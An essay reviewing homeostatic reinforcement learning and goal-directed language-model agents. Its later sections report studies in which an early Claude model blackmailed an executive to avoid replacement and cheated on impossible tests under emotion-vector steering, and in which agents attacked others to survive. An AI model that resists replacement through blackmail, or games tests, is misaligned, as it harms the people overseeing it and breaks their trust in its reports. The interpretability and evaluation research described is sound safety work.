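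d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n)

H is the agent's internal state, a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, and hᵢ* is the set point of variable i. The exponents m and n control how steeply the drive rises. Reward is the drive before an outcome minus the drive after it:

r = d(H before) − d(H after)

Take m = 4 and n = 2, and let food raise an energy variable by 3 units per dose. With only one need, the drive is then the square of the deficit. (The deficits and doses are invented.)

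| Situation | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 6 below its set point, one dose | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Energy 3 below, one dose | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Energy at its set point, one dose | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Energy 6 below and water 8 below, one dose of food | 73.4 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Energy 6 below, a double dose | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The same dose gives a reward of 27 to a very hungry agent and 9 to a slightly hungry one, so deprivation raises the value of food. Cos and colleagues wanted this effect, but their formula produced the opposite. A sated agent gets a reward of −9 because the dose takes it past its set point. Thirst cuts the very hungry agent's reward from 27 to 8.8, so one need can inhibit rewards that serve another. Similarly, in animals, thirst weakens responses for food and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

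A double dose of food gives more reward than a single dose, but less than twice as much, which makes the agent averse to risk. A certain single dose gives a reward of 27, whereas a coin toss between a double dose and nothing gives an average reward of 18, even though both options provide the same amount of food on average.

These effects depend on the exponents as well as on the idea that reward is relief. With m = n = 1, the drive is the sum of the deficits. A dose then gives a reward of 3 whether the agent starts 6 or 3 below the set point, and thirst makes no difference. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents that reproduce what experimenters had already seen in animals, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. They suggest that evolution sets the exponents and the set points. The two theories of reward would then be compatible, because the drive formula would describe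 the general form of the reward and selection would determine those values.

Predictions are a better test of the theory. Earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the degree of deprivation, so more food was always more rewarding to a hungry animal. Under the drive formula, the reward rises with the amount of food and then falls. To an agent that is 3 below its set point, 3 units of food are worth 9, 6 units are worth nothing, and 7 units are worth −7. The theory also predicts how animals will respond when a lever that has delivered 1 gram of food starts delivering 0.125 grams. An animal that only acts to stay above a lower limit should switch from pressing at a slow, steady rate to a fast, steady one. An animal that tries to stay close to its set point should press in a burst to make up the unexpected shortfall, then settle down. Keramati and Gutkin simulated both patterns but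 did not test them on animals.

### What the mouth can sense

Hull's theory had trouble with rewards that meet no need, such as saccharin, and with needs relieved by a route other than the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin respond by separating an outcome's actual effect on the body from the effect its taste leads the animal to expect. The actual effect changes the internal state, but the reward depends on the expected effect, so it can arrive immediately, before digestion.

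They apply this to an experiment by David McFarland, published in 1969, in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or directly to the stomach. Only the animals that received water by mouth learned to peck the yellow key. When McFarland divided the water between the two routes, the animals stopped once they had taken in a certain total, regardless of the route. In the model, water that isn't tasted gives no reward, but it still fills the body and so reduces the value of further water.

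The rats that learned a maze for milk delivered into the stomach are harder to explain this way, because on the simplest version of the account the milk should have had no value to them. Yoshida and colleagues also point to experiments in which mice came to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. An animal must therefore have some way to learn from the later effects of food and drink on its body, perhaps by correcting its expectations.

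A reward that relies on an estimate of relief can also make an animal eat more than it needs. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a bonus T to the reward, regardless of need. With the squared drive and a dose of K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A bonus of 6 on a dose of 3 raises it by 1, so the simulated animal keeps its energy above the level its body requires. With the same bonus, a smaller dose increases this effect, because the animal collects the bonus more often for the same amount of food.

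### Why maximising reward keeps the agent near its set points

The central result of the theory is that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviations from its set points, provided that it discounts the future. The proof takes two lines. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

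and collecting the terms for each drive gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is less than 1. A behaviour therefore maximises the total reward exactly when it minimises the second bracket, the discounted sum of future drives.

Suppose two agents start with a drive of 36. One eats at once, so its drive falls to 9 and then to 0, earning it rewards of 27 and 9. The other lets its drive rise to 100 before reducing it to 0, earning −64 and 100. Without discounting, both totals are 36, because any increase in the drive cancels out when the agent later reverses it. The agent would therefore have no reason to eat now rather than nearly starve first. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 35.1 and 26, so eating at once is better.

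In this theory, discounting is useful because it stops an agent from putting off relief indefinitely, though psychologists often treat it as a kind of impatience. Because of discounting, the theory also predicts that an animal facing two events, one that brings it closer to its set point and one that takes it further away, will choose to have the helpful one first.

The theorem concerns an agent that has already found the best behaviour. An animal that is still learning could die while it finds out what is dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin therefore simulated agents with one internal variable, which each action moved up or down by 1. The set point was 0 and the agents started at 30, knowing nothing. A long run of steps away from the set point was unlikely, and each such step brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it from the same position. One agent never went beyond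 40 in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61.

Whether this is reassuring depends on where the lethal limit is. A limit of 100 would have killed none of the agents, but a limit of 50 would have killed at least one. The agents could also undo any step with another of the same size. A robot that can fall down a flight of stairs in one step would not get the same gradual warning.

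### Shivering before the cold

Hull's critics had objected that animals often eat, drink or warm themselves before they have a deficit to relieve. In the new theory, this behaviour follows from maximising future reward. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell shortly before a spell of cold. At each point it can shiver, which raises its temperature, or do nothing. At first it lets its temperature fall below the set point of about 35.5°C during the cold. After training, it shivers at the bell, so its temperature rises slightly and the cold then brings it back down. When there is no bell and no cold, it doesn't shiver.

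A simplified example with invented numbers shows why shivering early helps. Suppose that the cold lowers body temperature by 4 degrees and that shivering at the bell raises it by 2. An animal that waits stays at its set point until the cold comes, then falls 4 degrees below it. An animal that shivers early is first 2 degrees above its set point and then 2 degrees below. With the squared drive and γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of drives is 0 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 for waiting and 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 for shivering early, so the simulated animal accepts a small deviation now to avoid a large one later. If the drive were the plain distance from the set point, the sums would be 3.6 and 3.8, and waiting would be slightly better. Anticipation therefore also depends on how the drive grows with that distance, at least when the preparation itself moves the animal away from its set point.

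Rats show a similar pattern with alcohol, which lowers their body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, a distinctive cue preceded each daily injection, and over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats received the cue but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had been warming themselves in advance.

This is allostasis, and Keramati and Gutkin's account explains it without a separate mechanism. In a rival account, an expected demand shifts the set point, which then triggers a reflex. In theirs, the set point stays fixed and the animal learns what to do, so it should also be able to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when it hears a signal that cold is coming.

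### A changed need and a changed action

The drive formula determines what an outcome is worth, but, as with the two can-collecting robots, only an agent that has stored what its actions lead to can use a changed value at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that habits can still respond crudely to needs if the agent multiplies every stored value by the ratio of its present drive to its drive during training. This is close to Hull's multiplication of habit by drive and has the same weakness, since greater hunger strengthens the habit of seeking water as much as the habit of seeking food. Keramati and Gutkin show that the rule is exact only when all needs grow or shrink by the same proportion.

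They also use the formula to interpret the difference between cues and actions. An animal can update the value of an outcome by experiencing it in the new state, as Balleine and Dickinson's thirsty rats had to do with sugar water. It can also estimate the relief without first tasting the outcome in that state. Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2011 that responses to cues work this way, and Robinson and Berridge's results with salt-deprived rats, reported two years later, fit that proposal well.

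### One learner or one for each need

If reward depends on a need, the agent has to sense the need, or the same food will seem to give a reward of 27 on one occasion and −9 on another for no reason. Sensing needs makes learning harder because it multiplies the number of states. A robot that stores one set of action values for each of 100 places has 100 entries in its table. If it also has to distinguish ten levels of each of four needs, it has 100 × 10⁴, or a million. Researchers have therefore turned to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values and can generalise between similar states.

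In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues asked whether one network should handle all of an agent's needs. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated near a different corner. It had an internal variable for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Each variable fell by 0.004 per step and rose with the amount of its resource at the agent's new location. The agent could see only the squares immediately around it and had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

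One version used a single network and one combined drive, with exponents of 4 and 2 as in the examples above. The other used four smaller networks with about the same total number of adjustable parameters, 1.09 million. Each of the four received the same inputs but learned from the relief of only one need. The program added up the four networks' values for each possible move and picked the move with the highest total.

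The versions differed most in how much random exploration they needed. The single network did better when it started with random moves and reduced them over thousands of steps. The four networks matched or beat the best single network with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also serves as exploration for the others. When the need for water dominates, for example, the agent goes to places where the network for food can learn something new.

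Halfway through the agent's life, the experimenters also fixed one variable at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The four networks kept the other three variables steady, while the single network's control of them got worse and did not clearly recover. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this robustness to the separate modules.

The drive formula suggests another explanation. A variable fixed at 20 is 15 away from its set point and adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the root. Correcting a deviation of 1 in another variable then earns the single network only about 0.002, whereas the separate network for that variable still earns 1. The one need the agent could not relieve therefore removed nearly all of the single network's reward for relieving the others. Because the two versions were learning from very different rewards, the test may not show that one network is worse than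 four. A single network trained on the sum of the four separate rewards would have been a useful control. The lesson for engineers is much the same, though, because with the combined formula one broken sensor could make a robot neglect everything else.

Dulberg and colleagues tried several discount rates for the single network, found that γ = 0.5 worked best, and used it for both versions. At that rate, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The agents were good at staying in range in a small, stable world, but the experiment hardly tested whether they could prepare for distant needs. Their follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), proposed that the advantages of separate modules might also explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

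### Bodies that change all the time

In the original theory, an agent's internal state stays the same when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reaches its set points can stop acting. Laurencon, Gutkin and colleagues gave their agent a body that changes continuously. Their version of the equivalence theorem holds in continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum.

The simulated agent lives in a closed two-dimensional area with resources at fixed, hidden locations. It can turn, walk, run, eat and sleep. Moving increases its muscle fatigue, and staying awake increases its need for sleep. Above one level of muscle fatigue the agent can no longer run, and above a higher level it can no longer walk. When it is tired enough, it can only sleep. The agent can sense how far each variable is from its set point, but it has to learn how its actions affect them. One neural network learns to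 predict changes in the body and surroundings, and a second estimates the total discounted drive to expect from each state.

After training, the second network estimated that future drive would be lower near whichever resource the agent lacked. The agent had learned where to go for each need. Laurencon and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept. They present maps of the network's estimates but do not report survival times or compare the agent with another kind.

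*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) continues this work and criticises Konidaris and Barto for setting the priorities of the drives from outside, when animals work them out for themselves. But the drive formula also sets priorities from outside, though less visibly, because whoever chooses the units decides how much temperature counts against energy. A deviation of 2 degrees Celsius contributes 2⁴ = 16 to the sum, while the same deviation in Fahrenheit is 3.6 degrees and contributes about 168.

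Yoshida and colleagues applied the drive formula to simulated bodies with joints, which have to keep variables such as energy and temperature in range. The agents learn to coordinate their whole bodies to move, even though the reward has no term for walking, because their energy runs down and they can relieve the drive only by reaching food some distance away. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021) compared several ways of turning a drive into a reward and found that using the change in the drive worked best. Later versions learned from camera images, and one controlled a physical robot.

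The theorem implies that, in principle, penalising the agent at every step for its current drive leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding it for reducing that drive. Any difference in results would therefore have to come from how easily the agent learns. The comparison supports one way of using a drive over others, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a drive to learn to walk. Agents in simulated bodies also learn to walk when they are rewarded only for forward movement.

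### Whether a need is more than a reward function

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They compare a squirrel that maximises food with a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Both need perception, memory and knowledge to do well in a complicated world. They suggest that intelligence may emerge from many different rewards, because a rich enough environment demands these abilities even for a simple goal. If they are right, the robot could become competent by maximising cleanliness, without ever being hungry.

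This hypothesis concerns what reward could produce and doesn't specify how long an agent would take to learn. Singh's earlier work with Lewis and Barto shows why learning time matters, since their box-opening agents did better with a reward that differed from the goal. The hypothesis could be true even if drives gave agents a large practical advantage. It conflicts only with the stronger view that an agent cannot become flexible and capable without drives.

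Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number represents conflicting objectives poorly. Dulberg and colleagues' results give some support for keeping the objectives separate during learning. But Dulberg's agent still added up the values before it moved, so it needed a common scale.

Formally, an internal need seems to be one choice of reward function, plus a sensor for the variable that the reward depends on. The proof of the theorem does not refer to a body. If D were the number of dirty plates in a kitchen and reward were the fall in that number, the same proof would show that an agent that maximised discounted reward would also minimise the discounted number of dirty plates.

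Advocates of homeostatic agents reply that the variables are not arbitrary. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man connect them to the agent's viability. They add that the agent's body is vulnerable, because the agent finds it harder to look after itself as its condition worsens. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) also connects the variables to viability. Laurencon and colleagues' agent is vulnerable in this way, since exhaustion can stop it from walking to food.

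This is a real difference between hunger and dirty plates, but it comes from how the body works, not from the reward. A kitchen robot whose motors weakened as its battery drained would be equally vulnerable. Even if it were rewarded only for clean plates, it would still have good reason to recharge in time, like Sutton and Barto's can collector. The formula also does not guarantee that a variable matters to the agent's survival. A designer could give a robot a set point for the number of red objects in view, and the robot would "relieve" that drive as readily as any other.

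A drive may still be the better choice for a particular learner. It gives feedback at every step, including between meals, and makes the agent stop when it has had enough. To support the competence claim, an experimenter would have to compare a drive with an equally frequent task reward, in agents that sense the same internal variables. Dulberg and colleagues gave drives to both of their agents, and Laurencon and colleagues had no comparison agent. In the closest experiment to such a control, from 2026, researchers found that a reward based on satiation gave no advantage in exploration once they controlled for subgoal rewards.

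Keramati and Gutkin limit the theory to rewards that a bodily system regulates, and leave out novelty, company and parents' sacrifices for their young. The psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield extend it to money by proposing that people set themselves financial targets that work like set points, so that earning money relieves a drive. This may help explain why a given sum seems worth less to someone who has already met a target. But if a savings target counts as a set point, so does any state that an agent tries to reach, such as a clean kitchen. The behaviour claim would then be true of every goal-directed machine, but only because "drive" had come to mean distance from a goal.

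## 2022 to 2026: language-model agents that pursue goals without a body

A single counterexample would refute the behaviour claim, and agents built from language models are the best candidates so far. They usually have no body and no set points to maintain. Yet since 2022 they have progressed from completing short exercises to completing software jobs that take skilled people many hours.

### A language model in a loop

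A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it to act as a helpful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The finished model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a scaffold, an ordinary program that carries out some of that text as commands. One common type of scaffold follows ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model alternates between reasoning in writing and acting.

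Suppose that a user asks such an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests:

1. The scaffold gives the model a prompt, a text that contains the user's request and describes the available tools, such as commands for opening a file, changing it and running the tests.
2. The model continues this text. It reasons in writing for a few lines and ends with a command to run the tests.
3. The scaffold runs them and adds the result to the text: one test expected 12 and got 11.
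4. The model continues the longer text and ends with a command to change a line in the file that does the counting.
5. The cycle repeats until the model declares the job finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or tokens.

The agent's goal is a sentence in the prompt. Past rewards influence its behavior through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. During the job, the weights stay fixed and the agent receives no reward, so it is like the can-collecting robot after someone has deleted the code that counts cans. The agent observes its environment through the results that the scaffold adds to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the whole text so far and the model is the policy.

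The agent and its environment form a closed loop, because the code it changes affects the next test result, which affects what it does next. A failed test plays much the same role as the error signal in Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purpose. The loop is looser than an animal's, because the files usually stay as they are while the model produces text, and someone could stop the agent for a week and restart it without harming it. Calling the tools a simulated body would make the claim that goals require a body empty, since every agent that gets information and acts on it would then have one.

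### Tasks that take people hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating agents by how long their tasks take people. Most of them worked at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the right kind of file from four names. One of the longer ones takes about eight hours and consists of making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, which gave a typical human time for most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

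p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is therefore the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which its chance is 80%, and for the models in the study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, the curve implies a 20% chance of success on tasks that take 500 minutes.

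The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR (2026) gives 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length.

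A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The human times also come from people new to the project. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems. The tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier ones. Statistical choices have a smaller effect, and METR (2026) estimates that capping tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The horizons depend more on the subject of the tasks, which originally all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and reports similar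 growth but very different horizons.

METR's findings are still relevant to whether the agents pursue goals, because an agent could hardly finish its typical long task without using the results of its own actions. Such a task involves finding the faults in a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of what the agent has already tried. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

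Kwa and colleagues also reviewed samples of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 had repeated actions that had already failed, while o1, a later model, did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its 32 failures, compared with 8 of 31 for GPT-4. The o1 failures were on harder tasks, so this does not show that o1 was less persistent overall. An advocate of drives might still say that o1 lacked something that keeps a hungry animal searching. Testing that would require comparing o1 with an otherwise identical agent that had a drive, which METR did not do.

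### Ability and effort

An agent can fail because it is unable to do a task or because it does not use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to separate the two. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and his colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − result of random choices) / (best result the agent's abilities allow − result of random choices)

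A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. For a block 8 cm high, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by 0.2 cm.

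To find out how tall a tower an agent was capable of building, the experimenters first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of this size and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated agent's 18 cm, and the real agent's 17.4 cm, the real agent has achieved 2.4 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random, and scores 0.8. Another agent that measures less accurately might be capable of only 17 cm. If its towers did average 17 cm, it would score 1, despite building shorter towers than the first agent.

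A second task gave the agents the blocks' heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A third task also required them to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with three to five blocks.

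Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

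This looks like a lack of motivation, which the competence claim would predict in an agent without drives. But another possible cause, according to Everitt and colleagues, is that developers trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. They compare this to animals, which always balance an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. If they are right, training gave these agents something like an animal's tendency to save effort, even though they have no body or metabolism.

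The experimenters also changed the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The discouraging prompt resembles telling an agent that an outcome is worthless, but here the agent could hardly have taken the statement as an order to build a worse tower. It may, however, have reproduced a pattern in human writing, where careless work often follows a remark such as "why bother". The study's authors acknowledge that all the tasks used blocks and that they had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Such models are now standard, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

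*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how well an agent kept to its goal when its environment changed. The agent's performance held up when the changes didn't make the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. It did worse on harder versions of the task, and things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task could distract it. A hungry rat can also follow a misleading cue, so distraction alone does not distinguish these agents from animals.

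Agents can also keep to a goal over long periods, though imperfectly. In the study of goal drift with share portfolios, the steadiest agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as their record of past actions grew and gave them more patterns to copy.

These results make the behaviour claim very hard to defend. Agents without drives or bodies change their actions when they learn that those actions don't work, such as when a test fails or the program replaces a move, and when someone gives the outcome a different value. None of the studies reproduced the full devaluation procedure used with rats. But a defender of the claim would have to believe that an agent that can trace faults through an unfamiliar program for hours can't combine two facts the way the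 rats did.

### "Desperate" and "calm" in Claude

Language-model agents may still have something like drives that nobody designed. Representing fear and anger helps a model predict what a frightened or angry person will write next, and those representations could later affect what it does as an assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Anthropic developed the model and employs most of the researchers.

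They began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result was a *vector*, a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text, since these could have come from the writing style or subject.

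The vectors responded to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user said they had taken a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, even though only the number in the message changed.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affected behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. By the standard Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with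 "hostile" added.

In a more serious test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's messages that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. The final version rarely does this, but it often recognises the situation as a test, so its behaviour there is less informative.

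| Change to the activations | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

Each of these changes was only 5% of the typical size of the activations. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less likely, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the feeling was good or bad. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" made blackmail more likely, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair to threaten him.

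The same two vectors also affected cheating. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task required a function that added up long lists of numbers faster than the computer could add them. The model could say that this was impossible, or it could cheat by using a formula that worked only because the numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly added it. The same change with "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. Adding "desperate" sometimes led to cheating while the model's written reasoning remained composed, so someone reading it would have had no warning.

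Adding a vector shows that a pattern can cause a behaviour, but not that it normally does. Subtracting a vector is more informative, because blackmail disappeared when the researchers reduced a pattern that was already active. Subtraction is still not conclusive, since it can also push a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other processes must contribute to such behaviour.

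### Whether these patterns are drives

In some ways, the "desperate" vector resembles an artificial hormone, because a single signal changes several kinds of behaviour at once. In one of the impossible programming tasks, its activity rose with each failed attempt and fell when the cheating solution passed, much like the rise and relief of a drive. But the model's weights did not change during the task, so the relief could not make cheating more likely the next time and was not a reward in Keramati and Gutkin's sense.

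The vector also responded to a measure of the agent's own condition. During a long programming session, it became more active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do, while the "happy" vector became less active. A token budget is about the closest thing such an agent has to a battery. But one session is only an illustration. The researchers could have tested for a drive much more directly by replaying the session with different amounts of budget left, as they had varied the dose of the painkiller, and checking whether the vector rose steadily as the budget fell and whether the agent changed how it worked as a result.

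The emotion vectors differ from a hormone most clearly in how long they last. Neal and Timmis's artificial hormone keeps part of its previous level at every step. The emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters for the next few words, and can switch to a character's feelings when the model writes a story. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a more lasting signal by training a classifier on conversations in which some speakers hid what they felt. The classifier identified the right emotion far more often than chance in similar conversations, but gave weak and confusing results on ordinary documents.

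However, a language-model agent might not need a persistent signal to maintain a lasting state. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw on any earlier part of the text when it produces the next token. An agent that wrote "I am nearly out of tokens" an hour ago can retrieve that fact whenever it matters, whereas an animal's hormones have to stay in its blood to keep affecting its behaviour. If internal embodiment requires persistent variables that regulate behaviour, the agent's record of its own work might qualify for as long as it remains in the text.

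The model uses the same vectors for a user, a character in a story and itself, and it seems to have acquired them mainly in pretraining. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. Neither publication claims that the model feels anything.

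The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* suggests that Claude's equivalents of emotions help it solve complex problems. This would support the competence claim, but the steering experiments measured preferences, blackmail, cheating and flattery, not how well the model solved problems that had honest solutions. The safety results were mixed, because steering the model toward "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but also made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

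### Agents that could die

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language-model agents something closer to a metabolism. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, and each had an energy level that fell by 2 when it moved and by 1 when it stayed put. Finding an energy source added 50. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included no instruction to survive, but it did include the rule that agents would die if their energy fell below zero.

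In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. The percentages and the spread of the results are consistent with six trials per condition, so 83% would be five trials out of six.

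The experimenters then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from three to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at three. Masumori and Ikegami see GPT-4o's result as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because the agent attacked less when the situation was only a game. The result seems to me to point the other way, because a hungry rat would stay just as hungry if it could be told that it was in an experiment. I find it more plausible that the extra sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing. With six trials per condition, though, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

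A further experiment tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. The agent's instructions were to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, most models always complied. When the path crossed poison described in the prompt as deadly, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some agents put their own survival before the task.

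But the agents that complied advanced fewer than 7 squares on average, compared with about 14 on the safe path, so they apparently died before they reached the treasure. If an agent expected this, entering the poison would have helped it do the task no more than staying out. It may have avoided the poison to preserve its chance of getting the treasure, much as Sutton and Barto's robot recharges so that it can collect more cans. The experimenters could have separated this motive from a desire to survive for its own sake by letting the agents reach the treasure and die afterwards.

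The experiment does show that an agent can act as if it had a need when a text describes one. The agent's energy was a number in the prompt, and nobody had trained it to keep that number high. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pretraining on human writing, in which people often reason about how to survive. The prompt probably encouraged it too, by reporting the agent's energy, age and descendants at every step and asking for its "thoughts and feelings". For the safety claim, this means that leaving drives out of an agent's design does not guarantee that it will never behave as if it wanted to survive.

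### Knowledge without senses

An agent also needs knowledge of the world to pursue its goals, and a model trained on text has learned about roses without smelling one. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of how strongly the meanings of about 4,400 words involved qualities such as emotion, sight, smell, or hand movement. The models' ratings agreed best with people's on features that had little to do with the body, less well on sensory features, and least well on movement features. Models trained on images as well as text gave ratings closer to people's on features related to vision.

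Models trained on both images and text can still miss details that a sentence implies but does not state. A sentence about a nail in a wall, for example, implies that the nail is horizontal. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tested such models and found that they were sensitive to implied colour and shape but not to size, orientation or volume. ViLT predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP did, despite having much less training data. The way a model combines images and text therefore seems to matter, as well as the amount of data it is trained on.

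These findings support the competence claim, but only where the missing knowledge matters to the task. An agent needs to know how fragile objects respond to a grip if it packs them, but not if it repairs a payroll program. The ratings also measure agreement with people rather than usefulness. An agent could have a poor idea of how a doorknob feels and still correctly describe how to open the door.

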